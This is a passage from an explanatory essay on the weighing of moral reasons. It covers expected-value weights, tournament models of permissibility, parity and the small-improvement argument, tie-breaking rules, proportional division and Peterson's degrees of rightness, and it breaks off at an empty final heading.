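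Some overlaps are unavoidable. If the warning would spare the partner illness (weight 4) and infertility (weight 2), then sparing the partner both is also a reason, with a weight of 6. Adding all three weights gives 12, which counts each harm twice, so 6 must be subtracted.

Sometimes the weights of two reasons can't simply be added, even though the reasons don't overlap. Tucker discusses a case adapted from Shyam Nair, in which crossing a bridge costs 25 dollars and there are two attractions on the other side, dinner with friends and a film. Suppose each attraction has a weight of 15 and the toll has a weight of 25. If there is time for both, the reasons for crossing total 30 and outweigh the toll. If dinner and the film are at the same time, both reasons for crossing remain, but their total can't be more than 15. Neither always adding the weights nor always taking the strongest reason gives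 the right total in both cases.

Tucker answers that the reasons to cross compete with one another because they derive from ends that can't both be achieved. The encyclopedia entry describes a more general approach, which is to weigh reasons only for fully specified options. "Cross the bridge" isn't fully specified because it leaves out what one does afterwards. "Cross and have dinner" and "cross and see the film" are each worth 15 against the toll, and "cross and do both" is worth 30 when it is available. Addition then always gives the right answer if the scorer has described the options in enough detail.

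### Weight as a change in expected value

In *Comparative Value and the Weight of Reasons* (2019), the economist Itai Sher measures a reason's weight by its effect on the act's expected value, which is the average of the act's possible values weighted by their probabilities. Weights then don't have to come from direct intuition, and the laws of probability account for overlaps between reasons.

For example, suppose the doctor's warning has a value of 20 if the infection is contagious and the partner has no immunity, and −4 otherwise. The doctor thinks each condition has a probability of 1/2, independently of the other. Both hold with a probability of 1/4, so the expected value of the warning is 1/4 × 20 + 3/4 × (−4), or 2. If the doctor learns only that the infection is contagious, the expected value rises to 8, so this fact has a weight of 6. Learning only that the partner has no immunity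 would also have a weight of 6. But learning both facts raises the expected value to 20, an increase of 18, which is more than the 12 obtained by adding their separate weights.

The weights do add up if one takes the facts in turn. Contagion adds 6, and the lack of immunity then adds 12. Taking them in the opposite order swaps the two weights but leaves the total at 18. This method also avoids counting overlapping facts twice. Learning that at least one of the two conditions holds raises the expected value from 2 to 4, a weight of 2. Learning afterwards that the infection is contagious adds only 4, because 2 of its 6 units are already in the total.

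However, with this calculation, a fact's weight depends on how likely the doctor thought it was. If the doctor had been 99 per cent sure that the infection was contagious, learning it would raise the expected value only from 7.88 to 8, giving the fact a weight of 0.12, although it matters just as much to the partner. The weight could instead be defined as the difference between the expected value if the infection is contagious (8) and if it isn't (−4), which is 12 however likely contagion was. But weights defined that way no longer add up to the total change. The method also requires a value for every outcome, so anyone who agrees with Ross about promises must first decide how much value a kept promise has.

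### More than two options

Researchers in logic and artificial intelligence have begun to turn these models into exact functions. Aleks Knoks, Leendert van der Torre and colleagues have proposed numerical balancing operators, which combine the weights for and against an option, and "detachment" functions, which derive verdicts from reasons, including one for Tucker's dual scale. In their 2024 paper, *A Principle-based Analysis for Numerical Balancing*, they state general principles and check which ways of combining weights satisfy them.

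*Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) treats a choice among several options in Tucker's model as a tournament. One option beats another if its requiring weight is greater than the other's justifying weight, and an option is permissible if no other option beats it.

Their example is Kamm's case of the café and the burning building, with weights from Tucker's 2025 book, *The Weight of Reasons*. As before, standing by has a weight of 500 against the rescue and none against the café, but the 500 is now purely justifying. The rescue has a justifying weight of 100 and a requiring weight of 100, so neither it nor standing by beats the other. The promise has a requiring weight of 25, so the café beats standing by. Against the rescue, the café has a justifying weight of 525 (500 for avoiding the burns and 25 for the promise) and a requiring weight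 of 25, so again neither beats the other. The rescue and the café are therefore permissible, and standing by is not. On a single scale with the same 500 and 100, the rescue would be forbidden.

With ten options there are 45 pairs to compare, and the weights might differ in each. Yu and colleagues therefore ask what happens if some things stay constant. Their main principles are:

- **Reason independence:** an option has the same reasons in its favour whatever it competes with.
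- **Weight independence:** a reason has the same weight in every comparison in which it appears.
- **Ground independence:** a fact that supports both of two options drops out when they are compared.
- **Unique ground:** no fact supports both options in a comparison or, in a stronger version, more than one option anywhere.

If reason independence holds, ground independence and both versions of unique ground are equivalent. If reason and weight independence both hold, each option has one justifying total and one requiring total, so 10 options need only 20 totals. An option is then permissible if its justifying total is at least as great as every rival's requiring total.

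In a tournament, whether two options can beat each other and whether beating is transitive also depend on the type of reason. If all reasons justify at least as much as they require, two options can never beat each other. With the two independence principles, beating is also transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), so at least one of any finite number of options is permissible. If all reasons require more than they justify, two options can beat each other, which is a dilemma. The paper claims that beating is transitive for these reasons too, but this appears to be a mistake. If A has a justifying weight of 1 and a requiring weight of 2, B has 1 and 10, and C has 9 and 10, then A beats B and B beats C, but A doesn't beat C because A's requiring weight of 2 is less than C's justifying weight of 9.

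The guarantee does not cover the café case. Avoiding the burns favours standing by in only one of the two comparisons that involve it, so reason independence fails. Ground independence holds, because the burns are left out of the comparison when both options avoid them. The guarantee therefore covers the simplest tournaments but not the kind of case that led philosophers to compare options in pairs.

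Yu and colleagues also suggest a way to choose among permissible options, which they illustrate with a judge deciding custody of a child. The child's stronger bond with the father has a justifying weight of 7 and a requiring weight of 3, and the better schools near the mother's home have weights of 6 and 2. Giving custody to either parent is permissible. Shared custody, which they add as an option with its own weights, loses to both. To choose between the parents, they compare the margins by which the two options pass the permissibility test. Each margin is the option's justifying weight minus the other option's requiring weight. The father's is 7 − 2 = 5 and the mother's is 6 − 3 = 3, so the father gets custody.

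This amounts to adding each option's two weights together, 10 for the father and 8 for the mother, which brings back a single number at the last step. They don't apply the rule to the café case, where its result is awkward. The café passes by 425 (525 − 100) and the rescue by 75 (100 − 25), so a person who followed the rule would keep the appointment and leave the child in the fire. Muñoz's comparison of requiring weights would rank the rescue higher, by 100 to 25.

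## Ties, and cases that only look like ties

Comparing margins would not help the doctor if the two sides weighed the same. Suppose the doctor gives the broken confidence a weight of 5 instead of 3. The reasons against the warning then total 6, and the single reason for it also weighs 6, so the weighted share is 0.5 and the net weight is 0.

Since the share ignores the size of the stakes, many other choices get the same score. Deciding whether to tell a friend about a small stain on his sleeve might deserve weights of 0.06 on each side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses a case from the novel *Sophie's Choice* that might deserve 600 on each side. A guard at a Nazi concentration camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and both will die if she refuses. Saving either child would score 0.5, the same as telling the friend about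 the stain. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong calls dilemmas like the mother's symmetrical, because the conflicting obligations are equally strong and have the same source.

If nothing counts for or against an act, the share is 0/0, which is undefined. The net weight is 0, as it is in the other three cases. To tell the four cases apart, one has to report the total weight beside the score: 12 for the doctor, 0.12 for the stain, 1,200 for the children and 0 where nothing counts either way.

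Even with the total, someone might write down 0.5 in several different conditions:

- Indifference is an attitude. An indifferent chooser doesn't mind which act happens, perhaps because little depends on it, or perhaps from tiredness.
- Exact equality is a relation between the acts. Neither is better, and either can replace the other in any comparison with a third.
- Parity, a relation proposed by the philosopher Ruth Chang, holds between two acts that are comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good.
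- Indeterminacy means that it is neither true nor false that one act is better, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

Weights of 6 and 6 represent exact equality, and there is a well-known argument that many apparent ties are nothing of the kind.

### The small-improvement argument

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, gives the argument its usual form. Applied to the doctor, it runs as follows:

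1. Warning the partner is neither better nor worse than staying silent.
2. A slightly improved warning, which the doctor gives in person instead of by letter, is better than the original warning.
3. The improved warning is still not better than staying silent.
4. If the original warning and silence were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. By 2 and 3, they are not equally good.
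5. So the warning is not better than silence, not worse, and not equally good.

Suppose the improvement has a weight of 0.1. The totals become 6.1 and 6, the share rises to 0.504, and on a single scale the doctor must now give the warning. A doctor who finds the choice as open as before has to conclude that the original totals of 6 and 6 were wrong.

Earlier versions of the argument concerned preferences, including one Ronald de Sousa used in 1974. Joseph Raz later applied the argument to the value of careers, and Sinnott-Armstrong applied it to the strength of moral requirements. None of them needed to claim that exact ties never occur. Two identical biscuits are exactly tied, because a little extra chocolate on one is enough to make it the better choice.

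Premise 3 depends on a judgement about a particular case, so Chang also gives a version that avoids such judgements. She compares a career in law with a career in philosophy as the lawyer's salary varies. Law is better if the salary is high enough and worse if it is low enough. She assumes that a single dollar can't turn law from the worse career into the better one, so there must be a salary in between at which law is neither better nor worse. If the careers were equal at that salary, 50 cents more would make law better and 50 cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would make the switch, which contradicts the assumption. Chang admits that this argument resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one hair never makes a man bald, but she tries to show that the resemblance is superficial.

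In *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, Reuter and Messerli (2017) tested whether people judge in this way. They asked 151 people to name a pair of drinks, events or courses of study where they couldn't say which was better, then offered a 5 per cent discount on one of the two. Between 37 and 51 per cent said that neither option was better even with the discount, which is premise 3. But many of these people rejected premise 2, saying that the discounted option was no better than the same option at full price. Courses of study, the most important choice, were the only case in which a majority of them (17 of 29) accepted premise 2.

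These rejections may be an effect of the questionnaire. When Reuter and Messerli asked another 103 people only the last question, between 85 and 91 per cent said the discount made the option better. The experiments give little reason to doubt premise 2, though they suggest that a small improvement settles many choices that people had described as undecided.

### Four explanations

The simplest alternative to parity is that one of the doctor's options is better, or they are exactly equal, and the doctor can't tell which. Donald Regan raised this objection against Raz. Chang answers with choices in which ignorance seems unlikely. If you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judge that neither tastes better to you, it is hard to see what fact you have missed. She also imagines an appointments committee that has studied two philosophers' work exhaustively and concludes that neither shows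 more talent. Its members have positive evidence for that conclusion, rather than merely lacking evidence that one philosopher is more talented.

In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang adds that a chooser needs only practical certainty, meaning enough confidence for the stakes. Being practically certain that you didn't leave a baby in the car takes more confidence than being practically certain that you turned off the kitchen lights. This reply helps less in the doctor's case, where the stakes are high and nobody is the final authority on moral weight in the way they are on the taste of their own tea. Schulz's *Parity versus Ignorance* (2023) still defends ignorance as the better explanation of hard choices.

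Raz concluded that the options are incomparable, meaning that no positive relation of value holds between them. Chang objects with the chaining argument. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they aren't equally creative either. Now imagine a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart, where each sculptor is slightly less creative than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. If one such small difference can't make comparable artists incomparable, he is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. So a fourth relation, which Chang calls parity, must hold between the two. Several philosophers have rejected this argument, and anyone who thinks that "comparable" has borderline cases will be suspicious of a chain of small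 steps.

Vagueness is the remaining explanation. *The small improvement argument* (Espinoza 2008) points out that the argument doesn't distinguish incomparability from a vague use of "better". John Broome defends the vagueness explanation in a chapter of *Value Incommensurability* (2022), edited by Andersson and Herlitz. He imagines many versions of the choice that faced Sartre's student. Leaving is definitely better if the journey to England is easy, and staying is definitely better if the journey is nearly hopeless. Broome holds that the versions in between are all borderline cases of "better".

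Broome once based this view on a "collapsing principle". Suppose it is definitely false that silence is better than the warning, but not definitely false that the warning is better than silence. The warning then has an advantage, and the principle counts it as definitely better. Luke Elson refuted the principle with an example from his own taste in holidays. He prefers large countries to countries that aren't large, and no other difference in size matters to him. France is borderline large. When France is compared with Ireland, which isn't large, the principle implies that France is definitely better and therefore definitely large. When France is compared with China, which is large, the principle implies that France is definitely not large, which is a contradiction. Broome accepts the counterexample but still thinks vagueness is the better account, partly because it allows the case for leaving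 to grow gradually as the journey gets easier.

Chang replies in the same book that stipulation can't settle a hard case. The doctor could decide to call the warning "better", as one might decide to call a balding man bald, but the substantive question of how the two acts compare would still be open.

Arithmetic can do little to settle this dispute, as a range of weights shows. If the broken confidence could reasonably weigh anything from 4 to 6, the share runs from 0.462 to 0.545. Improving the warning by 0.1 shifts that range only slightly, to between 0.466 and 0.550. It still includes 0.5, as premise 3 would lead one to expect. If the explanation is ignorance, one number in the range is correct and the doctor doesn't know which. If it is vagueness, each number is an acceptable way of making "weight" precise. Wlodek Rabinowicz analyses parity as a case where it is rationally permissible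 to prefer either option, and on that view the range could represent the weights a reasonable doctor may adopt. Only incomparability fits badly, because a range still puts both acts on one scale.

### Rules for a tie

The doctor has to do something, whichever explanation is right. Knoks and colleagues define six rules in their paper on numerical balancing. The table applies these rules to the warning at three levels of stakes. The cut-off of 2 in the fourth rule is invented, but the other numbers are theirs.

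| Rule | 0.06 against 0.05 and 0.01 | 6 against 5 and 1 | 600 against 500 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the sums | optional | optional | optional |
| Compare the products | required | required | forbidden |
| Compare the largest weights | required | required | required |
| Compare the sums, ignoring weights of 2 or less | optional | required | optional |
| Optional unless one sum is more than twice the other | optional | optional | optional |
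| Required if the sum for is above 100, otherwise forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | required |

Equal totals are a tie only under some rules. If a rule multiplies the amounts instead of adding them, its verdict oddly depends on the unit. For example, 500 times 100 is far more than 600, but when the same amounts are counted in hundreds, 5 times 1 is less than 6.

Knoks and colleagues also define Sensitivity, the principle that adding any new reason to a balanced case tips it. Comparing sums satisfies Sensitivity if each reason keeps its weight from case to case, but according to premise 3 of the small-improvement argument, hard choices do not behave this way. The "more than twice" rule does not satisfy Sensitivity, because adding 0.5 to one side of a case balanced at 5 against 5 leaves the act optional. But this rule also makes the original warning optional, at 6 against 4, so anyone who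 adopts it to allow for parity must accept that acts are optional in many other cases too.

The standard rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy permits both acts, since neither is outweighed, whether they are exactly tied, on a par or incomparable. A stricter principle, optimization, says that a justified choice must be at least as good as every alternative. This allows a choice between exactly equal options but not between options on a par. Chang thinks a choice can be justified between options on a par, but not between incomparable ones.

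If the options are on a par, permitting both lets the doctor make two permissible choices that together lead to a worse result than one available at the start. The doctor may choose silence over an immediate warning on Monday, then choose a late warning over further silence a week later, after the partner has spent another week at risk. This can't happen if silence and an immediate warning are exactly equal, because a late warning that is worse than an immediate one would also be worse than silence. Broome thinks that people may change their minds like this as long as they repudiate the earlier choice. Chang proposes that when the reasons we are given don't settle the choice, we can create a further reason by committing ourselves to one option, and that this reason counts against switching later.

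A cautious person might prefer to forbid an act when in doubt, but this rule can forbid every option. It forbids the doctor to warn the partner, because the partner's protection weighs exactly as much as the objections. Silence also has a share of 0.5, so the rule forbids silence too if it applies to both options. The last rule in the table comes closest to this attitude and has the same problem. Applied separately to the warning and to silence, it forbids both at 6 against 6 and requires both at 600 against 600. If there are no reasons either way, it forbids humming a tune and also forbids not humming it.

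Keeping the default avoids this deadlock by settling ties in favor of the normal practice. If that practice is confidentiality, the doctor stays silent, and patients know what to expect. In a hospital that routinely notifies partners, the same weights lead the doctor to warn the partner. But if patients' expectations matter morally, they should have their own row in the table, which means the two sides were never equal. If they don't matter, it is unclear why the default should win.

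Tossing a coin treats the patient and the partner evenly, which is why some people find it shocking. In her 2023 talk *How to Make Hard Choices*, Chang says a coin is fine for equally good options but seems a mistake for choosing a career or a spouse. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Hard Choices, Fredkin's Paradox and Is Ethics a Waste of Time* (2018) applies her view to medicine, where relieving suffering may conflict with supporting life or with parents' rights. It recommends deliberating and committing to some of these values over others, because this acknowledges what is special about them.

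Most of the people Reuter and Messerli surveyed accepted a coin toss in hard choices, and were as willing to use one there as between equally good options. This counts against Peter Schaber's claim that we find coin tosses inappropriate in hard cases. Chang claims that they are inappropriate, which a survey can't refute, although this one weakens her appeal to how things seem. A coin toss may also be least objectionable where the stakes are highest. If Sophie's children have equal claims, a toss would at least give each the same chance of being saved.

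### Dividing the good

Every rule so far lets one side win outright. Reiff (2009), in *Proportionality, winner take all, and distributive justice*, argues that the starting point should be to divide a contested good in proportion to the strength of the claims. If two patients need the same drug and their claims weigh 6 and 4, the first gets 60 per cent and the second 40. Courts do something similar when they reduce damages because the injured person was partly at fault. The weighted share is often a poor guide to the best act, but here it is the number used to divide the good.

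Proportional division also makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences near a tie. If the claims weigh 6 and 6, each patient gets half the supply. If one claim rises to 6.1, that patient's share rises to 50.4 per cent, whereas under winner-take-all that patient would get everything. This is a considerable advantage, since nobody can weigh claims to the nearest tenth.

Reiff starts from the widely accepted view that equal claims call for equal shares unless there is a good reason to depart from them. Equal division is then proportional division applied to equal claims. A critic could say that the winner should normally take all, and that we split the good in a tie only because there is no winner. Reiff answers that such a critic should toss a coin, which gives equal chances and still produces a winner. Our preference for equal shares suggests that winner-take-all was never the default.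 But that preference could instead come from the benefits of sharing, since half a drug for each of two patients may do more good than all of it for one.

He adds two restrictions. The weights must come from a single moral theory, because dividing a good between the verdicts of rival theories would be an unprincipled compromise. And anyone who makes a claim in bad faith should get nothing. If one person says some money was a loan and the other lies that it was a gift, they shouldn't split it.

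Reiff also allows that there can be good reasons for letting the winner take all, and discusses indivisible goods as a possible one. The doctor's warning is hard to divide in this way. Advising the partner to take a test without saying why is a third option with its own weights rather than half a warning, and it could be the worst of the three if the partner guesses the secret and skips the test. A lottery with chances in proportion to the claims would divide the chance instead of the good. At 6 against 6 it is a coin toss. With the original weights of 6 for warning and 4 for silence, there would be a 40 per cent chance that the doctor stays silent, although the warning has more weight.

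## Degrees of rightness

The scores in the previous sections measure how strong the case for an act is. Whatever the weights, the doctor's warning is still judged simply required, permissible or wrong. Some philosophers think an act can itself be right to a degree, from 0 for entirely wrong to 1 for entirely right, so the doctor who warns the partner might do something mostly right and a little wrong. They disagree about what the degree measures. Some compare each act with its alternatives, while Martin Peterson reserves degrees for conflicts between different moral aspects of a choice.

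### Compared with the alternatives

John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* that actions are "right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness". Peterson points out in *Ethics in the Gray Area* (2023) that, read literally, this means an act that produces half as much happiness as the best alternative is half right. He thinks the sentence was a slip, because Mill never mentions degrees of rightness again or uses them.

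Whether or not the sentence was a slip, it gives a formula for degrees of rightness. An act's degree is the happiness it produces divided by the happiness the best available option would produce. If the options produce 1, 2 and 3 units of happiness, their degrees are 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

Like the weighted share, this formula needs a true zero. If somebody measures happiness from a lower starting point and gets 8, 9 and 10 for the same three options, the degrees become 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The formula also fails when every option is bad. If the best available act produces −2 units and another produces −4, dividing −4 by −2 makes the worse act twice as right as the best one.

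Frances Howard-Snyder, who is sympathetic to degrees, describes a case that is awkward for the formula even when the numbers are all positive. Someone can press one of ten buttons, each marked with the number of people it will save. Pressing costs nothing. Someone who presses 9 has let a person die for no reason, and it would be strange to call that 90 per cent right. If each life saved cost the presser 1,000 dollars, pressing 9 would look much better. The formula gives roughly 0.9 in both cases, since the money makes little difference to total happiness.

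Ted Lockhart's definition avoids division. One act is more right than another in a given situation if the first would be right and the second wrong if they were the only two options. This ranks the three options above in the obvious order without assigning them numbers. But when only two options are available, the more right one is right and the other is wrong, so degrees of rightness add nothing to the ordinary distinction between right and wrong.

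The definition also doesn't always yield an order that numbers could represent. In Kamm's case of the café and the burning building, if the only options were going to the café and standing by, going would be right and standing by wrong, so going to the café is more right than standing by. In a choice between the rescue and either of these acts, both options would be permissible, so the rescue is neither more nor less right than either one. If acts that tie in this way must have the same number, the rescue would need the same number as both going to the café and standing by, whose numbers must differ.

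Brown (2016), in *The rightest theory of degrees of rightness*, raises a different problem, which is that Lockhart's test can't compare acts in different situations. Using a mobile phone in a cinema may be wrong, but it is much less wrong than using one while driving a heavy lorry and causing a major accident. Nobody has to choose between these two acts, so Lockhart's test can't rank them.

In Brown's own theory, "right" is all-or-nothing, while "more right than" is a comparison that comes in degrees. If the options produce 1, 2 and 3 units of some good, only the third is right. The other two are wrong, but producing 2 is more right than producing 1. Brown thinks a full description of an act's moral status needs both. Peterson considers this structure very close to Mill's sentence, with 2 units out of a possible 3 counting as right to degree 2/3.

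Comparing acts across situations requires a common measure, though, which could be Mill's proportion or the amount of good an act loses compared with the best alternative. Suppose one rescuer saves 999 people out of 1,000 and could just as easily have saved the last one, while another ignores the only person in danger. The proportions are 0.999 and 0, but each rescuer failed to save one person. The proportion better measures how much of the possible good got done, but the loss is a better guide to what each rescuer has to answer for. The loss also works when all the options are bad, because it depends on the differences between them and not on where the scale's zero is.

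### Better, more serious and more right

Two other views involve degrees without making any act partly right. Alastair Norcross defends scalar consequentialism, which ranks acts as better or worse than their alternatives by their consequences and calls none of them right or wrong. A person who gives a tenth of her income to charity does better than one who gives a twentieth and worse than one who gives a fifth, but on Norcross's view there is no amount she was required to give. His view therefore doesn't need a way to turn a score into a verdict. Sinhababu (2018), in *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way*, keeps the words "right" and "wrong" but treats them as degrees on a continuous scale.

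Thomas Hurka considers how serious a wrong is. Murder is more seriously wrong than stealing a car, which is more seriously wrong than breaking a promise to have lunch. There may be a parallel for right acts, since ending world poverty would be more importantly right than finishing a book review on time. Although murder is worse than car theft, car theft is still entirely wrong rather than partly right.

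The table applies these views to the three options that produce 1, 2 and 3 units of good. The last row combines the standard verdicts with Hurka's idea, on the assumption that a wrong is more serious the more good it loses.

| View | 1 unit | 2 units | 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard consequentialism | wrong | wrong | right |
| Mill, read literally | 1/3 right | 2/3 right | entirely right |
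| Brown | wrong | wrong, but more right than 1 unit | right |
| Norcross | worst | better | best |
| Standard verdicts with seriousness | more seriously wrong | less seriously wrong | right |

Howard-Snyder's examples of ranked advice fit several rows. A mother tells her teenage sons not to drink at parties, to phone her for a lift if they do drink, and never to drive home drunk. Her advice ranks three options, and a son who drinks and then phones has plainly done better than one who drives drunk. But the mother could call phoning less wrong, better, or partly right without changing her advice. Ranked advice is therefore good evidence that people compare acts in more than two grades, but much weaker evidence that an act can be right and wrong at once.

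### Several aspects at once

Peterson makes that stronger claim in *The Dimensions of Consequentialism* (2013). The basic example is a choice between two outcomes for Alice and Bob. In the first, Alice gets 100 units of wellbeing and Bob gets 50. In the second, each gets 60. The first outcome has more total wellbeing, and the second is more equal. Peterson concludes that each option is "a little bit right and a little bit wrong".

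He derives it from three claims. First, an act's rightness depends on several irreducible moral aspects, such as total wellbeing and equality. Second, the consequences of acts can't always be ranked from best to worst, because these aspects can't be weighed exactly against each other. Third, rightness and wrongness come in degrees.

"Irreducible" rules out giving each aspect a weight and adding them up. A theory that merged wellbeing and equality into one total would have a single aspect, however complicated. Peterson compares this to geometry, where the area of a square depends on one length, even if somebody describes it as length times width, while the area of a rectangle depends on two. By this test, many theories that seem to have several dimensions have only one. Douglas Portmore, for example, ranks outcomes first by how much moral reason an agent has to want them, and then by how much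 reason of all kinds taken together. Because he combines the two rankings into a principal one that determines what is permissible, Peterson classes the theory as one-dimensional.

Peterson holds that an act is entirely right only if it is optimal with respect to every aspect. In his example, act A maximises wellbeing but distributes it very unequally, act C does the opposite, and act B does fairly well on both. The wellbeing figures here are invented to match his description.

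| Act | Alice | Bob | Total | Gap | Degree of rightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 120 | 80 | 0.5 |
| B | 61 | 53 | 114 | 8 | 0.9 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 | 0.5 |

A utilitarian would call A right and the others wrong. A strict egalitarian would choose C, and someone who gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off would probably choose B. Peterson says that none of the three is entirely right. He suggests, as rough figures, that A and C are right to degree 0.5 and that B is close to 1, which he puts at 0.9 in one place and 0.99 in another. (A misprint gives the 0.99 to C, which would make C almost entirely right and half right in the same sentence.)

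It is harder to say how to get from the aspects to the degrees. We can reproduce the table by scoring each act on each aspect, from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, and averaging the scores. A scores 1 for wellbeing and 0 for equality, C scores 0 and 1, and B scores 0.9 on both. Peterson doesn't derive his figures this way, and there is good reason not to. Suppose we add a fourth act, D, that leaves Alice and Bob with nothing. Zero wellbeing is now the bottom of the scale, so C's score for wellbeing rises from 0 to 0.5 and its degree of rightness from 0.5 to 0.75. C is now much more right than A because we added an option that nobody would take. D scores 0.5, the same as A, because it is perfectly equal.

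A cleverer rule could deal with C, but D is a problem for the theory itself. D is optimal with respect to equality, so it seems to be right to some degree on Peterson's account, yet many people would call it entirely wrong.

Andrić and Tanyi (2015), in *Multi-dimensional consequentialism and degrees of rightness*, note that Peterson proposes a new method of aggregation in a technical appendix, but they doubt that any method can work if the aspects have no exchange rate. A tie shows why this worry is serious. Suppose we drop D and add an act that is slightly better than C because it gives Alice and Bob 31 units each. The new act must be a little more right than C, and it scores 0.517 under the averaging rule, which also makes it more right than A. But if wellbeing and equality have no exact exchange rate, one extra unit each shouldn't be enough to settle the choice. Precise numerical degrees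 have an exactness that, according to the second claim, the consequences lack. Peterson could say that his figures are only approximate, or that degrees of rightness needn't follow the ranking of consequences, but he would then have to explain what they do follow.

Risk also produces some odd degrees. Peterson treats it as a separate aspect, and holds that an act is right with respect to risk to the degree that it is likely to bring about the most wellbeing. Andrić and Tanyi, in another paper, test this on a case from Frank Jackson. A doctor has three drugs. One will certainly relieve the patient's condition without curing it. Of the other two, one will cure the patient and the other will be fatal, and the doctor can't tell which is which. Each dangerous drug has a probability of 1/2 of being the best choice, so each is half right. The safe drug has no chance of being the best, so its degree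 is 0. Peterson admits that it is somewhat counterintuitive to call the safe drug entirely wrong, but he prefers this verdict to the traditional one, on which one of the dangerous drugs is right and we can't know which. His verdict may be an improvement on the traditional one, but neither is a good guide to which drug the doctor should prescribe.

### Must the losing side show in the verdict?

Peterson's main argument for degrees is that without them, reaching a verdict involves an unjustified jump. Someone who moves from "A is right with respect to wellbeing and wrong with respect to equality" to "A is right" has left equality out of the verdict. He calls this a deontic leap. He contrasts ethics with football, where a team that wins 3–1 has won, and the other side's goal doesn't change that. In ethics, he thinks, every consideration has to affect the final verdict, so the equivalent of a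 3–1 win differs from the equivalent of a 4–1 win.

Andrić and Tanyi accept that the losing aspect should stay visible, but they deny that it must appear in the verdict. A complete moral description of the choice would state that A is right with respect to wellbeing and wrong with respect to equality, and then add the overall verdict. The verdict is enough for someone who only wants to know what to do, and the other parts explain why. Equality disappears only if one assumes that the verdict is the whole analysis, which is what Peterson has to show.

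Several philosophers discussed the argument in a 2016 issue of *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice* devoted to Peterson's book. Thomas Schmidt also keeps the all-or-nothing verdict and lists the conflicting aspects next to it. He thinks this is the only way to escape Peterson's conclusion without accepting degrees. *Rightness, parsimony, and consequentialism* (Crisp 2016) also defends the standard view against the charge of deontic leaps. Crisp argues that people who call an act right have already taken the losing consideration fully into account, even though calling the act right doesn't convey it.

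Peterson replied to Schmidt by replacing B in the table with an act B′ that is best for both wellbeing and equality. Schmidt would call both B and B′ right, and the difference between them would appear only in his supplementary remarks. Peterson finds this odd, because B′ is clearly better and the verdict doesn't show it. But Peterson's own verdicts don't distinguish B′ from an act that gives Alice and Bob only 50 units each. If that act replaced B′ and was still the best available on both aspects, he would call it entirely right too, although it produces less wellbeing than B′. He answers that the two acts are never alternatives to one another and that each has everything a right act needs. That is reasonable, but Schmidt can reply that B and B′ also belong to different situations, and that each might have everything he requires of a right act.

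Peterson's other reply is that an agent should act differently in some way when a choice involves a moral conflict, whereas on Schmidt's account the supplementary remarks make no difference to the choice. By analogy, someone who fully believes that it won't rain has no reason to carry an umbrella, and a person who carries one anyway must believe, to some degree, that it will. The analogy is weaker than it looks. A small chance of rain matters because the walker doesn't yet know whether it will rain, but the doctor may know everything about the case and still have broken a confidence. A conflict can also make a practical difference without changing the choice, since the doctor may owe the patient an explanation afterwards. Ross's view of rightly broken promises already allows for this without degrees of rightness.

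In his first book Peterson also argued that gaps in the ranking of consequences should carry over into verdicts on acts, so that if neither wellbeing nor equality outweighs the other, neither act is entirely right. Andrić and Tanyi see no need for this, because both acts can be entirely right when neither is more important on balance, just as either of two acts on a par can be permissible. In his later book Peterson concedes that it is logically possible to call every act right unless it is determinately worse than some alternative, and that this all-or-nothing rule works whether values are comparable, incomparable or on a par.

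Peterson also supports the argument with a distinction from Philippa Foot. In her terms, "this breaks a promise" is an "evidential" consideration and "this is immoral" is a "verdictive" one. Peterson allows that evidential considerations may stop counting once a verdict is reached, but says that verdictive reasons must remain. Andrić and Tanyi object that he needs a third kind of consideration, a verdict on one aspect of the act, which is neither a plain fact about the act nor a judgement of it as a whole. They also doubt that any verdict is a reason. As Jonathan Dancy argues, the features that make an act right are the reasons for doing it, and adding that the act is right doesn't supply another. If Dancy is correct, Peterson's extra reasons don't exist, and the argument has to rely on the claim about football.

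### When the best act is partly wrong

If an act must be optimal on every aspect to be entirely right, then every option is at least slightly wrong when aspects conflict. Howard-Snyder rejects this, and thinks that someone who does the best act available has acted entirely rightly. She imagines a choice between letting one baby live for 50 years and another for 51, and letting both live for exactly two. She would advise the first option without hesitation, and thinks nobody who chose it should feel guilty. Peterson's theory counts it as not entirely right, because the second option is more equal.

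In another of Howard-Snyder's cases, a lifesaver sees three people on one rock and one person on another, equally far away. She rescues the three and is too late for the fourth. Howard-Snyder says that to call this act partly wrong, we must be able to say what the lifesaver should have done instead. She couldn't have saved all four, and saving only the one would have been worse. Peterson thinks fairness matters in such cases. On Peterson's view, if two groups are close enough in size, it may be entirely right to toss a fair coin and give everyone an equal chance, but when the sizes differ enough, no option is entirely right. Telling the lifesaver to toss a coin doesn't help, though, because somebody will still die, and that will count against whatever she does.

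Howard-Snyder says that a teacher who gives a student a B should be able to tell her how she could have earned an A. Peterson replies that some students could not have earned one. The teacher should state the standard clearly to them but needn't pretend they could have met it. He thinks the standard for rightness likewise doesn't depend on what the agent can do, and he is prepared to give up the principle that "ought" implies "can". The reply makes sense for grades, which record how good the work is. But a student who did her best and got a B hasn't done anything wrong, and most people would say the lifesaver hasn't either. The comparison therefore supports scoring actions out of 1 better than it supports calling the low-scoring ones "wrong".

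Calling an act wrong matters because wrongness is connected with blame. Andrić and Tanyi argue that if doing wrong without an excuse makes people blameworthy, Peterson's theory implies that some people will be blameworthy whatever they do. Peterson could treat the lack of an entirely right option as an excuse, but that would excuse every option in the conflict, including an act that scores 0.1 when another would have scored 0.9. A more careful version would excuse only the most right act. The theory could then agree with ordinary judgements about blame, but it would do so by treating that act as if it were simply right.

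### How to choose among partly right acts

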